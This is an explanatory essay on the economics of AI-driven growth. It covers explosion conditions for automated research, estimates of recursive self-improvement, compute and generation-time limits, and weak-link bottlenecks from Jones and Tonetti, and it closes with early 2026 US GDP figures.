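Of these changes, only a recovery in fertility could remove the cause of the decline, but there is little sign of one. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found downward long-term trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and no clear levelling off. Spears and Geruso found no country where lifetime fertility had fallen well below two children per woman and later returned to replacement. That record covers only a few generations, so it can't rule out a recovery.

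Groups with large families might also become a larger share of the population. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose such a group starts at 1% of the population and grows by 3% a year while the rest of the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. It becomes the majority after about 130 years if its children keep having large families.

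Any recovery in birth rates would also take decades to add researchers. Children born in 2040 will mostly start research careers in the late 2060s, and in the meantime their parents may have less time for work.

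## How automating research could speed growth up

A country that wants more human researchers has to educate them or attract them from abroad. If machines can do research, it can buy more machines instead. That would create a feedback loop, because the machines' research would raise output and the country could spend the extra output on more machines.

The feedback loop in which wealth leads to more people, more ideas and then more wealth no longer works with human researchers, because people have fewer children as they get richer. If machines did the research, the loop wouldn't break for that reason, since a richer economy can spend more on computers. It could still weaken if ideas get harder to find faster than the number of machines grows.

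### How economists have modelled the loop

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which capital takes over tasks from workers. Suppose machines do a share f of research and people do the rest. One per cent more machines means f% more research effort, which eventually raises technology by f/β %. Better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. The final gain is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income and 1 − α is the labour share. Growth is explosive, in the sense of a growth rate that keeps rising, if the loop returns more than the 1% that went in:

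f / ((1 − α) × β) > 1

In this model, growth can explode while people still do part of the research, but only if β is low. With a labour share of two thirds and β at 3.1, the estimate for the American economy, the left side is only 0.48 even when machines do all the research.

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy argued more generally that growth models tend to produce explosive growth when doubling every input that can build up with investment more than doubles output. Human labour no longer builds up in this way, so it limits growth. If AI could replace workers, investment could increase the supply of labour too.

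Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), distinguishes two effects of AI on growth. AI that produces goods lets capital replicate itself, as when robots build robots, and this usually raises growth. Growth rises further if AI produces knowledge, because capital can then improve itself.

### The explosion condition

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, let research in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. This matters because some kinds of research, above all on computer chips, have a much lower β than the economy as a whole. Growth becomes explosive in their model if

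fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The terms are:

- fY, the share of workers' tasks in producing goods and services that AI takes over.
- fS, fH and fA, the shares of research tasks that AI takes over in software, in computer hardware and in all other technology.
- βS, βH and βA, the diminishing-returns parameters for those three kinds of research.
- 1 − α, the labour share.

The condition is easiest to understand by following a 1% increase in effective computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and the efficiency of their software. Software research gets fS% more effort, which eventually makes software fS/βS% better. In the same way, chips get fH/βH% better. Automated production raises output by fY%, including the effect of the extra capital it pays for, and other research raises output by fA/((1 − α)βA)%. If firms spend a constant share of output on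 chips, the number of chips rises by the sum of these two percentages. If the four effects together raise effective computing power by more than the original 1%, each round of increases is larger than the last.

The table uses a labour share of two thirds, a βS of 1, a βH of 0.2 and a βA of 3.1, except in the last column, where βH is 1.

| Where AI takes over a share f of the tasks | Left side of the condition | Share needed | Share needed if βH is 1 |
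|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.5 × f | 13% | 29% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × f | 17% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% | 100% |

The low thresholds come almost entirely from chips. A βH of 0.2 means that 1% more research effort eventually makes chips 5% better. Bloom and colleagues based that figure on past progress, and chips may not keep improving so readily as their parts approach the size of atoms. If βH were 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would more than double.

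The shares also weight tasks by their contribution to production or research, so automating 13% of the tasks on a list may not be enough. The simple formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If tasks are harder to substitute, the ones left to people limit growth more, although Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

### What the six-year simulation assumes

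Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation in which output becomes infinite, a point called a singularity, within six years. They calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors.

With those shares, full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 to the condition, which on its own would give steady rather than explosive growth. The 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.32, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research. The simulated explosion therefore needs AI to do at least a little work outside software research.

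The condition determines only whether growth speeds up, not when. If a single technology's growth rate rises by 0.3% for every 1% that the technology improves, the technology reaches infinity after 1/(0.3 × g) years, where g is its initial growth rate with continuous compounding. That takes about seven years if g is 50% a year, but about 170 if g is 2%. The six-year estimate therefore depends on how fast AI is improving at the start, and the six years begin only once AI has taken over those shares of the work.

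The speedup also depends on how long improvements take to put into use. A developer can use better software almost immediately, while better chips need new designs, machinery and factories. For this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less.

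### Do better algorithms get harder to find?

For software alone, the outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help at any one moment. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, research effort is proportional to the level of software A, and the ideas production function becomes

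growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

with c a constant. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a loop that fades. If λ is 1, the central estimates correspond to a βS between about 0.5 and 0.8, slightly more favourable to an explosion than the βS of 1 in the table.

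Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same lowers β to about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the result depends much more on whether r is really above 1 than on the exact value of λ.

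The estimate of r may be wrong for several reasons. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress they credit to better algorithms may have depended on the chips, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

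A more basic problem is that the estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model. Nobody knows whether research has had similar returns for training and running models. The historical estimates make an explosion plausible after full automation but are too imprecise to make it the expected outcome.

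### How much AI research AI already does

AI systems are doing a rapidly growing share of the work at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The 26% and 1% figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

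Neither figure measures the fS in the explosion condition. Counting code gives a routine line the same weight as one that makes a new training method work, and it leaves out the choice of what to try. Even if Anthropic's 26% were the right measure and held across the whole industry, it would contribute only 0.26 to the condition's total. AI would also have to take over about 15% of hardware research to bring that total to 1.

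AI models have had mixed results on tests of research skill. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. These decisions matter because choosing what to investigate is one of the tasks most likely to stay with people. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though these may take them hours or days.

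### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

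(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is taken to be 1. Based on past models, capability rises by an estimated 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, so gaining one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by at least 15%, which is enough to produce the next point.

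To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is a little over half the required strength. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be roughly tenfold instead of fourfold.

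Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion, because research also needs chips. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points come from different models.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even the top of that range works out at 4.4% per point, below both thresholds. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but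 the finding that the loop was too weak over this period looks fairly robust.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity last doubled over only five points, the current gain would already be 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening, partly because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests OpenAI finds this use increasingly valuable, but the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

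AI progress isn't necessarily slowing just because the loop can't sustain itself. Developers are still adding chips and staff every year, and the loop increases how much progress they get from those additions.

### Experiments need computing power too

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of the models it released. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power as before.

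More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they may not solve this if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model. Suppose an advance halves the compute needed for training. A company can use the compute it saves either to run twice as many experiments or to train a larger model. If it trains the larger model, its experiments have to grow too, and it can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion appears impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models.

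It is unknown whether experiments have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a more capable AI might choose its experiments better. But methods that look useless in small models sometimes matter in large ones. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of research labour and computing power to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

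Some algorithms also bring large gains only when developers train with enormous amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, with T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, improving algorithms further doesn't help until the developer gets more chips. Past progress would then overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because algorithms and chips improved together. Limited computing power is therefore a strong objection to an explosion through software alone. It is a weaker objection to the broader condition of Davidson and colleagues, in which extra output pays for more chips, although those chips take years to design and build.

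### How much research can happen at once

If AI could match top researchers at about the running cost of current models, the number of researchers would no longer be a constraint. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A day of research takes a model about 500,000 tokens, so that would be enough to run 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the number would be between 2 million and 200 million.

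How much so many researchers would speed up research depends on λ. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers speed up research a thousandfold. If λ is 0.5, they speed it up about 32-fold, and if it is 0.2, only fourfold. Economists have estimated λ from research workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, so a thousandfold expansion would be far outside the range of their evidence. λ would probably fall at that scale, because some problems depend on the answers to earlier ones and extra researchers would have to wait.

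Waiting also limits the whole feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that most models of the loop treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can help build its successor only once it has itself been built. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. For new AI models, this includes training runs, which can take three months or more.

If capability starts at 1 and each three-month round adds the square of the current level, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of the first year. In the continuous version of the same equation, it becomes infinite after three months.

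Ord proves that in the stepwise version, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Generations of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would all fit within 4 years. If no generation can be shorter than some minimum, capability stays finite however much each generation adds.

But the growth rate can still rise without limit. A 1,806-fold increase in one year would be very serious even though it isn't a mathematical singularity. The generation time is therefore a good reason not to take the singularity date in a growth model literally, but it gives little reason to expect slow progress. Developers can also shorten the rounds by improving an existing AI model after training instead of training a new one.

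### Whether cheaper AI can replace more capable AI

Many of these models treat AI research as a quantity of labour, so enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He distinguishes efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

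In his model, research output depends on both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour available, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. He uses an elasticity of substitution between research tasks of 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times the human output. If AI can do almost every task but the available chips supply only ten times as much labour as the human staff, research output can't exceed 11 times the human level, however capable the AI becomes.

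With a fixed stock of chips, acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return on research that must exceed 1.

| What improves | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

He estimated capability from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled every four to seven months. To turn it into a share of research tasks, he had to assume how many long tasks research contains compared with short ones, so the capability figure is less direct than the efficiency figure. But efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80% of his simulations.

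An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, so better data on this rate would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else in the model combined.

The 49% isn't a forecast, because Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need. A shortage of computing power for either would lower the figure. He also keeps the number of chips fixed, although growth could pay for more. Still, his result weakens the argument that millions of AI researchers would be enough by themselves, since they help only to the extent that they can do the tasks research requires.

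### From faster AI research to faster growth

AI could also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI can keep improving AI with only the narrow kind. An AI system can test within hours whether a change makes a program run faster, and use the result to improve. Progress in biology or factory work depends more on slow and expensive tests in the physical world.

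Even within AI research, gains could be uneven. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing needs to zero would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check.

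In the explosion condition, a narrow acceleration means that fS is high while fY, fH and fA stay close to zero. If βS is 1, software research can then add at most 1 to the total, just short of an explosion. If βS is lower, as Ho and Whitfill's central estimates suggest, software could keep accelerating by itself, but economic growth would still depend on what the software can do outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might solve old problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields remains slow.

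## Why tasks that resist automation could keep growth slow

If AI makes some tasks much faster and leaves others unchanged, total output depends on how well the faster tasks can substitute for the slower ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited too. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that don't improve cap total output. Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links".

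The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 after cold weather made the seals brittle, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

### How one slow task limits output

Suppose that building houses takes two tasks, design and construction, which each account for half the cost. With a σ of 0.5, and everything starting at 1, output is given by

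1 / houses = ½ × (1 / design + 1 / construction)

The table shows what happens if only design improves.

| Output of design | Houses built | Design's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Better plans save the builders some work, so output rises at first. The first tenfold improvement raises output by 82%, but the second raises it by only 9%. Even free and instant design could at most double the original output.

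Growth slows for the same reason. If productivity rises by 10% a year in design and 1% a year in construction, output at first grows by 5.5% a year. After about 26 years, design's productivity relative to construction's is ten times what it was at the start. Design then makes up 9% of spending, so output grows by 1.8% a year. In the long run, growth approaches 1% a year, the rate of the slower task.

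This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who illustrated it in the 1960s with live music. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to work that hardly gets more productive. The shift from goods to services that Vollrath described is the same process across a whole economy.

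Computers show how this can happen to a very successful technology. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, such a large increase in computing power should have raised that share. The share did rise in the late 1990s, when firms were finding new uses for computers, so it depends on the number of uses as well as on σ. The data also date from 2024, so they can't show what AI has done since.

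### What perfect automation of some tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In the housing example, s and σ are both one half, so output doubles. Jones and Tonetti set s at 2% for software. For cognitive work, they set it at half of all wages, which is a third of GDP.

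| σ | Output after automating software, starting from 100 | Output after automating cognitive work, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100.5 | 111 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 106 | 338 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 3,844 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the economy about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. With the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, automating cognitive work adds 19% (the paper gives 18%). As σ approaches 1, the exponent and the gain both grow without limit.

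The 2% share for software comes from the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Even a share of 4% would add only 4% to output at a σ of 0.5.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation assumes everyone whose work is automated stays idle. If the displaced cognitive workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so 19% is more realistic at first and 48% later.

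Charles Jones makes the argument for a general audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. He points out that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In one of the essay's examples, AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and raises GDP by 19%, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor. The 19% figure matches the formula with a σ of 0.2.

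In the slides for a talk of the same title, Jones (2026) says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If all 20 cost the same and σ is 0.3, the formula implies that output rises to 2.3 times its original level. That gain is small only relative to the infinite improvement in the 17 links, and few economists would call a doubling of income within a generation modest.

### How much is known about σ

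Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Economists have instead estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite an average estimate of 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues, and estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7 from two other studies.

These estimates should be higher than σ. When wages rise, a firm can use more of its existing machines and also automate more tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ describes only how well one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ.

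The evidence that σ is below 1 is much stronger than the evidence that it is 0.3. If σ were 0.7, the top of the range, perfect automation of cognitive work would make output 2.6 times as high. The estimates also come from a period when machines could do only some tasks, which may be why firms found substitution hard.

### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's account of American growth, firms have to complete a fixed list of tasks using either people or machines. A firm gives a task to machines once they become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. The result is

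TFP growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead in yearly improvement

For private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the first term at no more than −0.1% a year and the machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points or more. With a capital share of 0.35, these figures account for the actual TFP growth of 1.2%. If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower, because the work still left to people would have limited the gains from better machines.

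Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of economic growth to automation. This may be compatible with the 87% figure, which refers only to TFP, because TFP grew about half as fast as output per hour.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how quickly firms had automated tasks. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimated how much of each task machines did in successive decades. These estimates imply that machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated, on average, about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and they have not yet repeated it enough times to calculate a margin of error.

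The results depend heavily on these answers. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the machines' lead would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the contribution of people and other sources would rise from −0.1% to 1.1%. Nearly all TFP growth would then come from sources other than machines improving faster than people. The paper doesn't estimate how much growth would be lost by freezing automation in that case. Its conclusion is less sensitive to σ, since the loss is at least 57% even when σ is 0.1.

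Some evidence for the theory doesn't rely on ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth between capital and labour, and find that capital's productivity fell by 1.0% a year while labour's rose by 2.3%. The fall is odd because machines improved so much over the period. Automation would explain it, because it spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. Automation therefore probably mattered, but this evidence doesn't establish how much.

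### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate future growth, adding an ideas production function with a λ of 1 and a β of 3. New ideas make machines improve faster than people do, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection.

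In the first scenario, AI continues the past pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

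Tasks that resist automation make little difference to growth for a long time. In the first scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, but falls back towards 0.5%, the rate at which people improve, if they don't. Growth statistics from the next few decades therefore couldn't show which outcome lay ahead.

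Later versions have changed the fast scenario considerably but the slow one very little. In the slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth reaching 13% in the fast scenario and 3.0% in the slow one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a newer version of the paper, dates the 13% to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. The fast scenario's forecast for 2040 thus rose by about a third within months, even though the newer version assumes weaker links.

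The fast scenario in the March paper also starts in 2020, with growth already at 4.2%. American output per hour has grown by only 2.2% a year since late 2019. So far the economy has behaved much more like the slow scenario, and if the fast one happens, it will be later than the paper's dates.

In his essay, Jones calls an acceleration in growth "distinctly possible" but argues that machines would first have to take over the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that AI's dangers could arrive before its gains. In his talk, he gave the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than twenty years after a 2005 race for them in the American desert. He also suggested that electricity, engines and computers may have kept growth at 2%, in which case AI might only keep it there a while longer.

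### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also consists of many tasks, and those that resist automation could slow an AI's search for ways around the weak links in the rest of the economy. An AI system might propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to learn whether patients who took them lived longer.

The economist Benjamin Jones, who has worked with Charles Jones on AI and growth, studies this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, the paper suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research itself. Like them, Benjamin Jones measures tasks by their share of costs. This is more practical than counting tasks, because a laboratory's accounts show what it spends on staff and equipment, while a list of its tasks depends on who writes it.

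Research bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas make each other worse. Tadepalli calculated that AI that can do half of the tasks could increase research at most sixfold. If research stayed at that limit permanently, then with a β of 3.1, technology would end up about 78% more advanced than otherwise. With a σ of 0.3 instead of his 0.61, the limit would be only 2.7 times as much research, and technology would end up 38% ahead. Either gain would be large, but it would happen only once and take decades to arrive.

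### Whether the past is a guide to AI

Critics of the weak-link view mostly accept its logic but doubt that data from earlier machines apply to AI. Unlike a combine harvester, which can't learn to do accounts, a sufficiently general AI could take over one task after another. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it gives no special role to AI that improves AI. It also assumes that AI leaves λ and β unchanged, although AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

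Coey also expects companies to aim their research at whatever is limiting production. Baumol's cost disease strengthens this incentive, since the tasks that improve most slowly take a growing share of spending. But health care and education have offered the same incentive for decades, and their productivity is still hard to raise. The incentive will matter more if AI gives researchers new tools for these fields.

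Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies invested in them. Jones and Tonetti's model already lets capital do any task at which it is cheaper, so digital workers would change the results only if they could do more tasks than ordinary machines or improved faster. His point about joint work is stronger, because the model gives each task entirely to either a person or a machine. If AI helps a nurse or an electrician do the same job better, people could improve by more than 0.5% a year, which would raise the long-run limit on growth.

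In the July post, Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and that σ will then cease to matter because the remaining weak links won't be human labour. That overstates the point, because a low σ would still tie growth to the energy supply if energy were the weak link. But companies can build power stations far faster than a population can grow or learn, and an essential input that expanded by 20% a year would allow very fast growth.

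The timing of the robots is the least certain part of this argument. The estimate assumes that a trend found in tests of cognitive tasks also holds for physical work, and that robots will learn dexterity mainly from more data and computing power. Jones and Tonetti think people will likely keep doing some tasks for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

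Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, complained that many arguments about bottlenecks never include an estimate of how much growth the bottleneck would allow. Jones and Tonetti provide one. Their numbers may be wrong, but critics can now replace them one at a time and see how the estimate changes.

### Whether reorganising production weakens the links

σ might also rise as companies rebuild their work around AI. Factories finished reorganising around electric motors only in the 1940s, according to testimony by Rinehart (2026) to a US Senate committee. An economist who measured substitution between steam and electricity in 1900 would have found electricity much less useful than it became.

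Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model how this could happen with AI. They treat production as a sequence of steps, which firms bundle into tasks and jobs. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain, with no human work in between. Suppose a report takes ten steps and AI can reliably do all but the fifth. An employee then has to do that step and hand the work back. Once AI can reliably do the fifth step too, it can complete the whole report on its own. In their model, steady improvements in AI can therefore bring uneven and sometimes sudden productivity gains.

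EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that when some of a job's tasks disappear, the others may expand or new ones may appear. For example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are more radiologists today, and they are paid more, because they do much more than read scans.

Firms' ability to replace workers with AI also depends on scale. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats training a model for a task as a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more output. In their theory, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI results from such costs, so it can't be fixed. This elasticity, which measures how readily AI replaces people, is different from σ, which measures how essential each task is to the others. A fall in training costs could therefore speed up automation without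 making the remaining tasks less essential.

A higher σ is plausible, but there is still no direct evidence for it. Computers are the closest precedent, and their share of income fell over 25 years, even though firms had plenty of time to reorganise around them.

### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model gives an idea of how fast that is. As long as capital's share of income stays constant,

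growth of output per worker ≈ people's improvement + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation raises growth here because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, so that each of the weak links gets more labour.

If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, the past automation rate of 1.7% gives growth of about 3%. This is somewhat above the actual growth rate because the equation leaves out a small drag from other sources. The computer industry's automation rate of 4.2% gives growth of 6.5%. Growth of 30% a year needs an automation rate of about 18%, roughly ten times the past rate. The gap remains large for other values of σ, since the required rate is about 21% if σ is 0.2 and 13% if it is 0.5.

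Even then, tasks that machines can never do would end the boom. If people still do 19% of tasks and 5% of all tasks will always need them, automation at that speed would take over the other 14% in about seven years. Incomes would rise about sevenfold before growth fell back to the pace at which people improve at their work. The transformation could therefore still be as large as the industrial revolution, even if some tasks can never be automated.

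Faster progress on AI benchmarks is unlikely to settle the dispute. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Measuring x, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, would distinguish between the two views, if it were done across the whole economy and by a better method than asking a chatbot. If x is still about 2% in the early 2030s, despite much more capable AI, that would be strong evidence for the weak-link view. A rate above 10% would mean that the past was a poor guide. Physical work is the first place to look, because a robot that could learn most manual jobs without separate engineering for each would remove many weak links at once.

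## What AI has added to the economy so far, and what forecasters expect

AI can raise GDP through the building of data centres and through its use at work, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. Building data centres raises GDP immediately, because construction counts towards GDP whether or not the data centres are ever used. The gains from using AI come later, and only if it helps staff produce more per hour. American statistics for 2026 contain plenty of evidence that construction has raised GDP, but very little that the use of AI has.

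### Investment and imports in the third quarter of 2026

American GDP grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending, software and the AI buildout. Business spending on equipment grew at an annualised 21.8% (Khaleej Times, *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October*, 2026). Spending on information processing equipment, which includes computers, grew even faster, at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

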